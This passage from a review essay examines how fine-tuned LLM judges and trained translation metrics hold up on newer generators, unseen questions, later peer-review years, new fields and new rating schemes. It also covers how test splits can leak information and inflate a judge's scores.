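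FutureProof is negative in all nine rows, from −0.9 to −6.2 points, and averages −3.6. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned judges struggle with newer models. But the base judges also did worse on strong responses, by 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points, probably because strong models' wrong answers are more convincing. Compared with the base judges, judges trained on weak responses were on average 19.4 points more accurate on weak responses and 19.3 points more accurate on strong ones, so almost all of the gain carried over to strong responses.

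The results varied between judges. The Mistral judge in the last row lost 3.5 points more than its base judge, while Ministral with DPO lost 3.1 points less than its own. Some of the gain should also transfer easily. The base judges scored between 28 and 41%, which suggests that they often changed their verdict when the order changed, and a judge can learn to stop doing that without getting better at maths.

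RefreshAdvantage is a better measure of what an old judge lacks, because it compares two judges on the same responses. It is positive in every row and averages 4.1 points. Supervised fine-tuning gains 0.3 to 2.0 points from the newer responses, DPO gains 4.3 to 7.0, and the combination gains 4.0 to 7.6. The 7.6 belongs to Ministral with both losses. (The paper's discussion credits it to Mistral 24B with DPO, whose listed accuracies give a gain of 4.4.)

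BackCompatibility ranges from −3.3 to +2.1 points and averages −1.1, so a retrained judge can usually replace the old one with little loss. The abstract describes DPO-trained judges as consistently improving on this measure, but the DPO-trained Mistral judge lost 2.3 points.

Together the two measures separate familiarity from the general value of the data. Let m be the benefit of testing a judge on the kind of generator it trained on, and let b be any benefit of strong training responses whatever the test. Then

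RefreshAdvantage = b + m and BackCompatibility = b − m,

which gives m = (4.1 + 1.1) / 2 = 2.6 points and b = (4.1 − 1.1) / 2 = 1.5 points. Specialising in one group of generators was therefore worth 2.6 points on average. That is a real effect of overfitting to the generators, but a small one beside a gain of 19.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the researchers trained only the two Mistral-family models. FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4. The researchers suggest that changing the generator matters less when questions depend on knowledge than when they depend on long reasoning.

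The strong generators date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of them solved more than half the maths problems. Models have improved since then by much more than the gap between the two groups, so a judge trained on responses from 2024 might lose more performance on responses from today's models than these figures suggest.

### New questions

To measure the effect of familiar questions, the researchers gave each judge new responses to two sets of questions, one from its training set and one it had never seen. The generators were the same as in training. The measure is

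QuestionGen = Acc_unseen − Acc_seen.

On maths it was negative in 17 of 18 comparisons and averaged −4.9 points, with a worst case of −10.2. This time the two sets were about equally hard for the base judges, whose accuracy on them differed by only 0.3 points on average. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from overfitting to the training questions.

The worst case was the Mistral judge trained on strong responses with both losses. Training raised its accuracy from 37.7% to 81.3% on familiar questions and from 38.0% to 71.1% on new ones, so about a quarter of its gain on familiar questions depended on having seen them before. The judge may have remembered the answers, since every training pair contained a correct solution. A judge that remembers that a problem's answer is 42 can spot it in a solution by any generator. The largest of the three models usually lost the most on new questions,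 which fits this explanation, though the researchers didn't test it.

On MMLU-Pro the average loss was 2.8 points, compared with 0.8 for the base judges. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, chance can produce a difference of two or three points between sets, so the averages are more reliable than any single comparison.

The same thing could easily happen with expert reviews. If five chatbots answer each medical case and a developer splits the answers at random, most test answers will concern a case from the training set. The judge may have learned the diagnosis in training, and its score will overstate how well it judges new cases. Buckley and colleagues avoided this with PrecepTron by holding out whole cases. For an exam board that sets the same questions every year, accuracy on familiar questions is the right figure to report, because the judge is meant to remember the answers.

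### Peer review in later years

Peer-review labels also depend on the reviewers. A conference's submissions, topics and many of its reviewers change together from year to year, so if a judge does worse on a later year, any of these changes could be the cause. Good results on a later year show that the judge works despite these changes, but they don't show how it would handle changes in whatever stayed the same.

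Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphReview*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, with the reviewers' average score as the label. The model scores each paper and also compares it with similar papers, including some that earlier conferences had accepted. A version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google devised for ranking web pages, then combines the scores and comparisons. Each paper's final rating is its entry in the vector π that satisfies

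π = λMπ + (1 − λ)z,

where z holds the model's own scores, rescaled to add up to 1, and M passes rating from each paper to the papers that beat it or drew with it. With λ = 0.2, the model's own scores keep most of the weight. The comparisons still mattered a good deal. On 500 held-out papers from the same year, the system predicted acceptance correctly 90% of the time, and 76% without the comparisons. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the reviewers' scores.

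Zheng and colleagues then applied the system to 500 papers from ICLR 2026 and 500 from ICML 2025, another machine-learning conference. On a scale from 0 for the lowest-ranked paper to 1 for the highest, they report that the median poster (an ordinary accepted paper) came 0.43 above the median rejected paper at ICLR 2026 and 0.39 above it at ICML 2025. Papers the conferences chose for greater prominence came 0.11 and 0.13 above the posters. An older system, NAIPv2, separated posters from rejected papers by only 0.21 and 0.27.

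The order was therefore right in both new settings. How much accuracy the system lost is less clear, because Zheng and colleagues give no such gaps for 2025 and no accuracy for the later papers. For ICLR 2026, their significance test implies that the system ranked a poster above a rejected paper in roughly 93% of pairs, if the three groups were of equal size, as intended. In the 2025 evaluation, it ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one in 96% of pairs. The samples differ in their mix of papers, but the comparison shows no sign of a large drop.

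Both figures are suspiciously high for a task on which reviewers disagree so much. One possible reason is that authors revise papers after acceptance, and the final version of an ICLR paper includes a line identifying it as published at the conference. Zheng and colleagues describe downloading the papers from OpenReview, the site that hosts the reviews, but do not mention choosing the version that reviewers saw. If the system read final versions, it could have learned to recognise accepted papers by their polish or even by that line. Testing on a later year would not reveal this, because the later papers would contain the same clues.

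Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, did match each paper's original submission with its first reviews and scores. Their system is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to check and questions to answer. Each strength or weakness in its final review must cite entries in the log. They trained and validated it on 4,011 papers from ICLR 2025 and tested it on 1,000 from ICLR 2026. Part of its reward in training was

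r = max(0, 1 − |ŝ − s̄| / 9),

where ŝ is its overall score for the paper, from 1 to 10, and s̄ is the human reviewers' average.

On the 2026 papers this measure averaged 0.88, so the system missed the reviewers' average by about 1.1 points. An untrained model with 397 billion parameters, prompted to follow the same procedure, averaged 0.72 and missed by about 2.5 points. Training on one year's scores therefore seems to have helped the system predict the next year's, but perhaps mainly by teaching it to give scores near the middle. The average human rating was 5.2 in the training papers and 5.3 in the test papers, so usually answering 5 would have worked well in both years. Unlike a correlation, this measure doesn't show whether the system could also tell good papers from bad ones.

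The untrained 8-billion-parameter judge's average of 0.13 is of little use here because it mostly reflects unfinished reviews. Even after supervised fine-tuning, the model produced a valid review only 29% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99%.

Fang and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on the original reviewers' opinions. They used versions of 115 papers from other conferences, each with one planted error, such as a conclusion that no longer followed from the results. Their system found 27% of the errors. Two older review systems, CycleReviewer and DeepReview, retrained on the same ICLR papers, found 2% and 5%. Yet on the 2026 papers, those two averaged 0.84 and 0.85 on the score measure, barely below the new system. Predicting next year's scores evidently takes little ability to notice faulty reasoning, which also bears on whether peer reviews are a sound target.

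Five experienced reviewers also compared reviews of 50 of the 2026 papers without knowing which system had written each one. They preferred the new system's reviews to those of every alternative for how useful their advice was, how closely they referred to the paper and how deeply they engaged with the technical content, though some margins were very small.

*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further in replacing the original reviewers. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 criticisms from conference reviews, using replies from the reviewed papers' authors to work out how each problem could be fixed. Given a paper and a type of weakness, such as missing theoretical justification, the model describes the problem and suggests a revision.

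The test used 50 papers from 2025 and 2026 that were not in the training data. Independent reviewers read the papers without seeing the original reviews or the authors' replies, and identified 175 weaknesses. Two annotators rated each model's comments from 0 to 2 without knowing which model had written them. The trained model and a prompted GPT-5.1 did about equally well at describing a real weakness (1.68 and 1.67) and at being technically correct (1.66 and 1.64). The trained model did much better at proposing a sufficient fix (1.70 against 1.23) and at being useful to the authors (1.68 against 1.34).

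New people supplied both the targets and the ratings, so the model could not have got these scores by predicting what the original reviewers would say. The test is weaker evidence about whether the judgement holds over time, because it has no group of earlier papers to compare with. It also doesn't include the model before training, and the model had the advantage of knowing what type of weakness to look for. In a separate test with 360 weaknesses that the papers didn't have, the model correctly reported nothing 78% of the time and made up a problem the other 22%.

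One habit from training did carry over to the new papers. In 17% of its comments, the model presented a particular revision as necessary when others would have worked, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1. Ma and colleagues suggest that training on revisions encourages this. The habit comes from how they built the dataset, not from any one reviewer, and was visible only because the annotators looked for that kind of error. The researchers also caution that the test doesn't show that the learned judgement transfers to other conferences, disciplines or reviewing norms.

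### Retraining on newer responses

A developer can update an ageing judge through continual retraining, which means training the existing judge further on newer material. This takes less computing than starting again from the base judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* tested this with the DPO judges for maths, giving each judge trained on weak responses one further pass over the strong ones. This took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge. The table gives accuracy on unseen questions, in percent.

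| Judge | Tested on | Old judge | Old judge, updated | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | strong responses | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | weak responses | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Ministral 8B | strong responses | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Ministral 8B | weak responses | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 24B | strong responses | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 24B | weak responses | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

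The update helped the Llama judge with strong responses but did almost nothing for the other two. All three remained 3.7 to 4.3 points behind a new judge. The paper's discussion says that a new judge's advantage approaches zero for Ministral and Mistral, but the accuracies contradict this. It also correctly reports that FutureProof improved for all three judges. However, FutureProof is the difference between accuracy on strong responses and accuracy on weak ones, so it can improve because accuracy on weak responses falls. This explains most of the improvement for Ministral and Mistral, which became slightly worse on weak responses and hardly better on strong ones.

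The update helped more on questions from the training set, where accuracy on new strong responses rose by 2.5 points for Llama, 3.0 for Ministral and 3.3 for Mistral. For Ministral and Mistral, the extra training seems mostly to have strengthened memorization of particular questions. Including new questions in an update might therefore matter as much as including new responses.

The size of the update also matters. These results used β = 1, which keeps the judge fairly close to where it started. With β = 0.1, which lets it move further, accuracy on strong responses to unseen questions fell to 53.1% for Ministral and 62.4% for Mistral, both below the old judge, while Llama's rose to 38.4%. A developer who updates a judge without testing it on unseen questions could easily make it worse.

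For a judge trained on expert reviews, continual retraining also saves computing but not labels, and physicians' labels usually cost far more. In this experiment, the update needed fewer training steps than the new judge but used the same 70,000 newly labelled pairs. Those labels were free because the answers came with a key. A hospital that has already paid for new labels might as well train a new judge and keep whichever does better. Continual retraining could still be the better choice when there are only a few hundred new labels, too few to train a judge from scratch, but the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't test training a new judge on old and new responses together, which would need no extra labels if the developer had kept the old ones.

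Detecting that a judge needs retraining takes a fair number of labels. The researchers recommend checking each judge separately, since neither the model nor the recipe reliably predicted how much accuracy it would lose. If a judge is right about 60% of the time, distinguishing a four-point fall from chance takes roughly 1,200 labelled pairs from the old generators and as many from the new. With 100 of each, even a ten-point fall could be due to chance.

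## Does it carry over to other fields and rating schemes?

A judge trained on diagnoses may later have to score consultation notes, and a judge trained to choose between two answers may have to give marks out of five. Machine translation has the longest record of how judges perform after such changes, because its researchers have trained judges on professional translators' assessments for years.

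### How translators mark errors

Translation researchers call an automatic judge a metric. COMET, one of the most widely used trained metrics, outputs only a number. A language model turns the source text, the translation and a human reference translation into vectors, and a small network uses them to predict the score a person would give.

The training scores come mostly from WMT, an annual conference that runs competitions for translation systems and metrics. Some are direct assessments, in which a person gives a translation one overall score. Others follow MQM (multidimensional quality metrics), a scheme in which a professional marks each faulty stretch of text, assigns it a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and rates its severity. The score usually follows from the marks:

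score = −(5 × major errors + minor errors).

Suppose the instruction "take one tablet twice a day" in a patient leaflet is translated, in a clumsy sentence, as "twice a week". MQM subtracts five points for the wrong dose and one for the clumsiness, giving a score of −6. The translator marking the errors never picks a number from a scale, so MQM leaves less room for personal habits in using one. Translators still differ in how many errors they mark and how severe they judge them to be.

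### The biomedical test

By 2022 trained metrics led the WMT rankings, and the organisers described them as robust to different fields. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, because WMT tends to reuse the same kinds of text, such as news, from year to year. They had linguists with medical experience mark about 25,000 translated segments from biomedical abstracts, in 11 translation directions. The linguists found no errors in 72% of segments, compared with 45% in WMT, but the faulty segments lost an average of 7.6 points, compared with 4.1 in WMT.

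The researchers compared four kinds of metric. BLEU, chrF and TER count words or characters that the translation shares with the reference. BERTScore and Prism use a language model, but nobody has trained them on human scores. COMET, UniTE and BLEURT did learn from human scores, and GEMBA and AutoMQM prompt a large language model. Since some test sets are easier than others, the researchers looked at each metric's lead over word matching:

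lead = τ(metric) − τ(average of BLEU, chrF and TER),

where τ is Kendall's tau with the linguists' scores. The trained metrics had a much smaller lead on biomedical text than on WMT text, and sometimes no lead at all. BERTScore and Prism showed no such drop. The prompted metrics lost a great deal too, which is awkward for the view that training on human scores is to blame, although their developers have not published what the underlying models learned from.

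Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with different amounts of each kind of WMT label to find which stage was responsible. The table shows some of the resulting tau values.

| Training | WMT text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| One pass over direct assessments | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| One pass over MQM scores | 0.285 | 0.234 |
| One pass over each | 0.333 | 0.280 |

The right-hand column doesn't fall sharply with more training, as it would if COMET had started out good at medical text and then lost that ability. The researchers also improved the underlying language model on medical text, which helped BERTScore but not COMET. They therefore attribute the weakness to both stages of fine-tuning on human scores, not to the underlying model.

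The table supports a milder conclusion. Training on direct assessments raised COMET's tau by 0.206 on WMT text and by 0.211 on biomedical text, so what COMET learned from them carried over in full. Adding MQM training raised tau by 0.009 on WMT text and lowered it by 0.002 on biomedical text, a small difference. COMET's lead shrank mainly because word-matching metrics did better on the biomedical abstracts and COMET didn't. COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical test.

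Adding 1,000 biomedical judgements to COMET's training data raised its tau from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328, so the first thousand brought more than 60% of the gain. Some of the gain may come from learning the linguists' preferences, since the training and test segments came from the same marking exercise. Zouhar and colleagues standardised each annotator's scores, without which training was very unstable, but this removes differences in leniency and leaves those preferences in the scores.

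### The 2025 translation competition

In 2025, WMT changed both its test material and its rating scheme (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The organisers chose longer, deliberately difficult texts in 16 language pairs, many of them new to the competition. For 14 pairs, they replaced MQM with error span annotation, in which annotators mark errors and their severity without categorising them, then set an overall score from 0 to 100 on a slider.

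The table's third column reflects how often a metric and the annotators agreed on which of two translations of the same text was better, or that the two were equal. The last column measures their agreement on which of two translation systems was better overall. Both are averages over the 14 pairs with reference translations.

| Metric | Trained on human scores | Single translations | Whole systems |
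|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (similarity to the reference) | no | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF (shared characters) | no | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| Control that sees only the translation | yes | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | no | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4, prompted | no | 0.352 | 0.833 |

Simple comparison with a reference beat the trained metrics at both levels, though only by a small margin on single translations. This had not happened in other recent years. The control's score is more worrying because it was within 0.05 of COMET-22's, even though the control used neither the source nor the reference. Trained metrics may largely measure how a translation reads rather than whether it is faithful.

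The organisers leave the cause open, but one of their checks explains much of the result for whole systems. Some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on metrics like COMET. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while YiSi-1 barely changed, from 0.791 to 0.789. About three-quarters of the gap between COMET-22 and YiSi-1 therefore came from the tuned systems rather than from unfamiliar languages or texts. The same could happen to a hospital's judge if developers tune their chatbots to score well on it.

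The 2025 data also cast some doubt on word matching as a baseline in the biomedical test. Agreement for YiSi-1 and the word-matching metrics was about 0.15 lower on language pairs with poor references than on pairs with good ones, while agreement for COMET-22 was only 0.04 lower. Zouhar and colleagues had commissioned new references for the biomedical abstracts and had a second group of annotators check them. This probably raised agreement for the word-matching metrics, which would make the trained metrics' decline look larger than it was. It would also explain why BERTScore, which relies on the reference, kept its lead.

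The trained metrics failed more clearly on unfamiliar kinds of error. Some systems translated English into Serbian in the Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic, and annotators gave such output almost no points. A second human annotator detected these failures with an F1 of 86% and Claude 4 with 73%, but MetricX-25 reached only 49% and COMET-22 only 42%. The trained metrics had presumably seen few translations of this kind in training. Prompted models were not reliably better, though. GPT-4.1 detected failed translations into Bhojpuri with an F1 of 39%, lower than several trained metrics.

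Developers have begun to tell the model which rating scheme to use. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes training MetricX-25 on both direct assessments and MQM scores from 2015 to 2023, where the input specifies which type of score to predict. Training may not require detailed error markings. *Remedy-R* (2025) presents a judge that was trained without them and reasons about a translation before scoring it. It matched or beat leading trained metrics on the 2023 and 2024 WMT tests, which are closer to the usual material than the 2025 test.

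*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that agreement varies substantially with the scheme, the language pair and the field, among human annotators as well as language models. It covers 70 language pairs as well as WMT data from 2023 and 2025. On some tasks, a language model agreed with people as well as they agreed with one another. A lower score in a new field can therefore be due to noisier labels as well as a worse judge.

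### Judges tied to one scheme

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the first three test sets, which require comparisons, and Pearson's r for the last, which requires scores.

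| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82 | 68 | 45 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66 | 69 | 40 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 78 | 72 | 54 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 25 | 29 | 16 | 0.86 |
| Prometheus, scoring each answer separately | 54 | 45 | 48 | – |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 76 | 57 | 0.74 |

Changing the rating scheme hurt performance most. Prometheus, the best judge at scoring, did very badly when it had to compare two answers in one prompt. When the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, it closed about half of its gap with GPT-4 on the JudgeLM test. Its separate scores therefore contained some information about which answer was better that its direct comparisons missed. The two judges trained only on comparisons did poorly at scoring, while Auto-J, which was trained on both, did better.

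Judges' performance fell less on new material when the rating scheme stayed the same. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat it. However, PandaLM was 16 points behind JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test.

The abstract reports that fine-tuned judges surpass GPT-4 on their own test sets, but only Prometheus clearly does. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for that test, so Prometheus's higher score shows that it reproduces those labels better than a later version of GPT-4 does, not that it has better judgement.

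The researchers argue that fine-tuning had turned these judges into classifiers for a single task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, which can classify or score text but not write it, on the same data as judges built from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, a model about 20 times larger. On the JudgeLM test, DeBERTa got 81% and Vicuna got 82%. On the PandaLM test both got 72%, though DeBERTa's F1 was nine points lower, and on the Prometheus test their correlations were 0.84 and 0.83. DeBERTa fell well behind only on the Auto-J test (32% against 48%), probably because it reads at most 512 tokens and many of those items are longer.

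DeBERTa's results suggest that a judge can do well on most of these tests without the abilities that make large models useful. They are weaker evidence about what the large judges learned. Huang and colleagues point out that DeBERTa's scores on the Prometheus test correlated at 0.95 with the Vicuna judge's, while both correlated at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. But any two models that learn the predictable part of the same labels will agree closely, whether they learned sound rules or shortcuts.

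Changing the instructions provides better evidence. When the researchers asked Auto-J and Prometheus to judge one quality, such as factual accuracy, the results were about the same as with the original general prompt. This is what we would expect if the instructions no longer affected the models' judgments. The one exception, which the paper doesn't discuss, was a safety test on which the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

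The judges also preferred polished answers. On four sets of answer pairs in which the wrong answer looked better, perhaps because it was longer or more fluent, they chose the right answer 17 to 47% of the time. Random guessing would get 50%, and GPT-4 got 64 to 77%. DeBERTa also scored near or below chance, but usually did better than the large judges.

Huang and colleagues suggest using a fine-tuned judge only where it is confident. They measure how widely the judge spreads its next-token probabilities, subtract the same measure for the base model, and send the least confident half of the items to GPT-4. On four test sets, this raised JudgeLM's average accuracy from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, so selecting by confidence added roughly three points.

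### What later judges changed

Most of the judges in that study learned from labels by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and all are old. Newer judges often learn to reason before giving a verdict, which seems to help them on unfamiliar material. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with conversations in which ordinary users had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. Several language models evaluated each pair, discussed their disagreements and reached a verdict. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions that ended with the users' choice and trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write out such a discussion by itself. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the right verdict, productive discussion and the correct format.

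The table gives the percentage of correct choices on two benchmarks held out of this training. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small differences in content and is unaffected by style.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| Verdicts only | 87.8 | 76.3 |
| One model's reasoning | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Panel discussions | 89.5 | 83.8 |
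| Panel discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| The same, then 200–500 labels for each benchmark | 93.3 | 90.0 |

Training on bare verdicts gave a modest gain, and training on the discussions gave a much larger one on RM-Bench, where a preference for polish hurts a judge most. The labels were the same, so the extra gain must come from what the judge learned to do before answering. Some of that gain probably comes from knowledge copied from the much larger models in the panel.

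Specialised judges still have the weakness that Huang and colleagues found. Skywork-Critic, with 70 billion parameters, scored 90% on RewardBench but only 75% on RM-Bench. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model with no training as a judge, scored 90% on the first and 85% on the second. All four benchmarks in the study ask for a choice between two answers, so they don't test whether the new judges can also switch to scoring.

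The last row of the table shows the effect of specialisation. For each of the four benchmarks, Qian and colleagues took 200 to 500 labelled pairs from separate but related datasets, had the panel discuss them and trained a set of LoRA matrices on the discussions. This took about five minutes per benchmark and raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.5 points. Even 200 pairs helped, and more than 500 added little. The largest gain, on a benchmark with only 620 pairs, amounts to about 22 more correct choices.

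These figures are encouraging for a hospital with a few hundred physician labels, but its task would be harder. Some of the source datasets contained only correct answers, so the researchers had another model write the wrong ones. Telling right answers from these wrong ones is probably easier than grading two imperfect answers as a physician would. The method also keeps only pairs on which the panel's verdict matches the label, so it discards the pairs from which the judge would learn to correct the panel's errors. Qian and colleagues chose LoRA to preserve the judge's general skills, but they don't report how a judge specialised for one benchmark performs on the others. A developer who knows which field each item belongs to could at least switch off the LoRA matrices for items outside the judge's specialty.

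### From a shop chatbot to hate speech

In their study of soft prompts, Janusko and colleagues tested a judge in a new field with the same five-point scale. They trained 32 input vectors on 9,615 replies by a shopping chatbot and tested them on 1,941 more. The gains were very large, partly because the base judges were so bad. The smallest model's Krippendorff's alpha with the annotators rose from −0.76 to 0.75 for bias and from −0.75 to 0.74 for toxicity.

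Clearer instructions could have produced much of this improvement. The base judges worked from a short rubric. When the researchers instead gave them the longer guideline written for the annotators, without any training, alpha for toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and from −0.54 to 0.64 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The guideline had mixed effects on bias and personalisation, and trained soft prompts did better than the guideline. Trained Qwen also beat two hosted OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities, but those models had only the short rubric.

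The headline figures slightly overstate performance because the researchers trained each soft prompt from two starting points, random numbers and a short instruction, and reported whichever did better on the test set. This probably matters little for the larger Qwen model, whose results hardly varied between training runs, but the small Llama model's results varied much more.

The researchers tested whether the toxicity judges had learned more than the patterns of one dataset by applying them to 940 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text for detecting subtle hate speech. Three of the four base judges had a negative alpha on these statements. The soft prompts improved all four models. The best reached an alpha of 0.619, with 78% of its scores within a point of the human ones, and the next best reached 0.41. Both fall short of the 0.67 conventionally required for tentative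 conclusions. The best result came from the larger Qwen model with the prompt that started from an instruction. The prompt that started from random numbers had done better on the shop data, so a developer who chose between the two by their shop scores would have picked the one that transferred less well.

It is unclear what transferred. ToxiGen's scale runs in the opposite direction to the shop data's, so the researchers reversed its labels to match. If a judge had the scale backwards before fine-tuning, it would improve a great deal just by learning that 5 means harmless. Testing the longer guideline on ToxiGen would have helped show how much of the improvement came from this, but the researchers tested only the short rubric there.

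They also removed the rubric, leaving the trained vectors as the only description of the task. Qwen did slightly better than before, while Llama's alpha for toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58. So the vectors can encode a description of the task in at least some models, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this description from the annotators' behaviour.

### Judging creative writing

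Reward models often learn from comparisons in which one answer is wrong, unsafe or badly written. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests how well they judge pairs in which both answers are sound. The researchers had 20 language models write stories, poems, speeches and other pieces in English and Chinese, then removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or obvious failures to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same piece.

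Four conventional reward models, which output a score without reasoning, chose the preferred piece 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen prompted language models averaged 53.9%. The paper contrasts the 52.7% with accuracies of about 95% on RewardBench and attributes the drop to the removal of objective cues. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in their texts and in whose preferences they record. A direct test would remove the cues step by step from one set of pairs.

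Two of the four reward models in the paper have identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error. The paper emphasises accuracy swings between genres, such as 18% on Chinese poetry for one model and 82% for another. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so they probably come from only 11 pairs, and 18% would mean two correct choices. The lengths aren't fully matched either, since the preferred English pieces varied about three times as much in length as the others.

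The three reward models that reason before scoring did better, averaging about 65% over both languages. The 81.8% in the abstract is one model's score in one language. Reasoning alone didn't help the prompted judges, since OpenAI's o3 scored 48% in English. The better reward models had also been trained on preferences, so a judge may need both reasoning and preference training. These results fit those of Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose judge learned from professional editors but was still weak at choosing between two human writers.

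### Which parts of a judgement travel

Moving a judge to a new field often changes the subject, the rating scale and the people who supply the labels all at once. None of these studies varies them separately, but the results suggest a rough order of importance.

The ability to tell clearly good work from clearly bad work seems to transfer best, provided the judge gives its verdict in a familiar form. COMET's gain from training on direct assessments carried over to medical abstracts, and JudgePanel's gain from training on everyday conversations carried over to harder material. Training a judge to reason about an item appears to help transfer more than training it on verdicts alone.

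A judge's rules for expressing a verdict transfer poorly. These include whether to compare answers or score them, which end of the scale is good, and where a 3 becomes a 4. They are easy to replace, often with a better guideline or a lookup table. A judge that fails under a new scheme may therefore still have useful judgement. Prometheus, for example, showed useful judgement when it could score each answer separately.

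Knowledge of which faults matter in a particular field partly carries over. A judge trained in another field is a reasonable starting point, and a few hundred to a thousand labels from the new field can improve it noticeably. Taste may carry over least, judging by the results on creative writing, but the reward models tested had mostly learned from other kinds of preference and may never have acquired much literary taste.

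Only the translation metrics were trained on professionals' labels, so this order is a guess for physicians' or mathematicians' reviews. A developer who wants to use a judge trained on such reviews in a neighbouring specialty should first collect some labels there.

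## Which held-out tests separate skill from imitation of the reviewers?

A test can overstate a trained judge's skill if the test items share something with the training items that future items will lack, because the judge can exploit it. Statisticians call this data leakage. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of errors affecting 329 papers across 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every field. When they corrected it in a group of papers on predicting civil wars, complex machine-learning models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Reading those papers would not have revealed any of the errors.

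### Seven ways to split the data

The table lists the common ways to choose a test set, roughly from loosest to strictest. The order is rough because the splits prevent different kinds of leakage. For example, a developer who holds out reviewers but reuses their cases prevents leakage from the reviewers but not from the cases.

| The developer holds out | A gain can't come from | It can still come from |
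|---|---|---|
| Random items | remembering an item's score | remembering cases, recognising generators, copying reviewers |
| Whole cases | remembering the answer to a case | recognising generators, copying reviewers |
| Whole generators | recognising a generator's style | copying reviewers, and remembering cases if they recur |
| Everything after a date | patterns that ended with the training period | anything that stayed the same, often including the reviewers |
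| Reviewers | copying one reviewer's personal habits | remembering cases if they recur, habits that the new reviewers share |
| A whole field | cues that work only in the training field | shortcuts that work everywhere, such as rewarding length |
| Cases and reviewers together | remembering cases, copying personal habits | habits and shortcuts common to both sets of reviewers |

A random split suits independent data, but reviews are seldom independent because many items share a case, a generator or a reviewer. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) warns that standard cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set, is generally over-optimistic for such data. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a constructed example with 600 short brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 people. Accuracy is 97.0% on randomly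 held-out recordings and 71.0% on people absent from training. The higher figure would be the right one for a device that only those 30 people will use.

Zhang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned judges on random samples. On some datasets, they had also discarded the items on which people disagreed most. A study of autism diagnosis similarly left out borderline cases, and Kapoor and Narayanan count this as leakage because those cases are often the hardest.

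Splitting by case, as PrecepTron's developers did, also keeps an item and its altered copies on the same side of the train-test split, which would have prevented the leak in Wang and Lee's experiment.

Splitting by generator prevents a judge from scoring well by recognising, say, the best chatbot's usual layout. Much of the experience with such splits comes from research on synthetic speech, where models learn to predict listeners' ratings. *On the Use of Self-Supervised Speech Representations in Spontaneous Speech Synthesis* (2023) describes four tests of one such predictor, which held out random clips, particular texts, whole speech systems and a whole collection of recordings. The predictor's developers did not hold out listeners.

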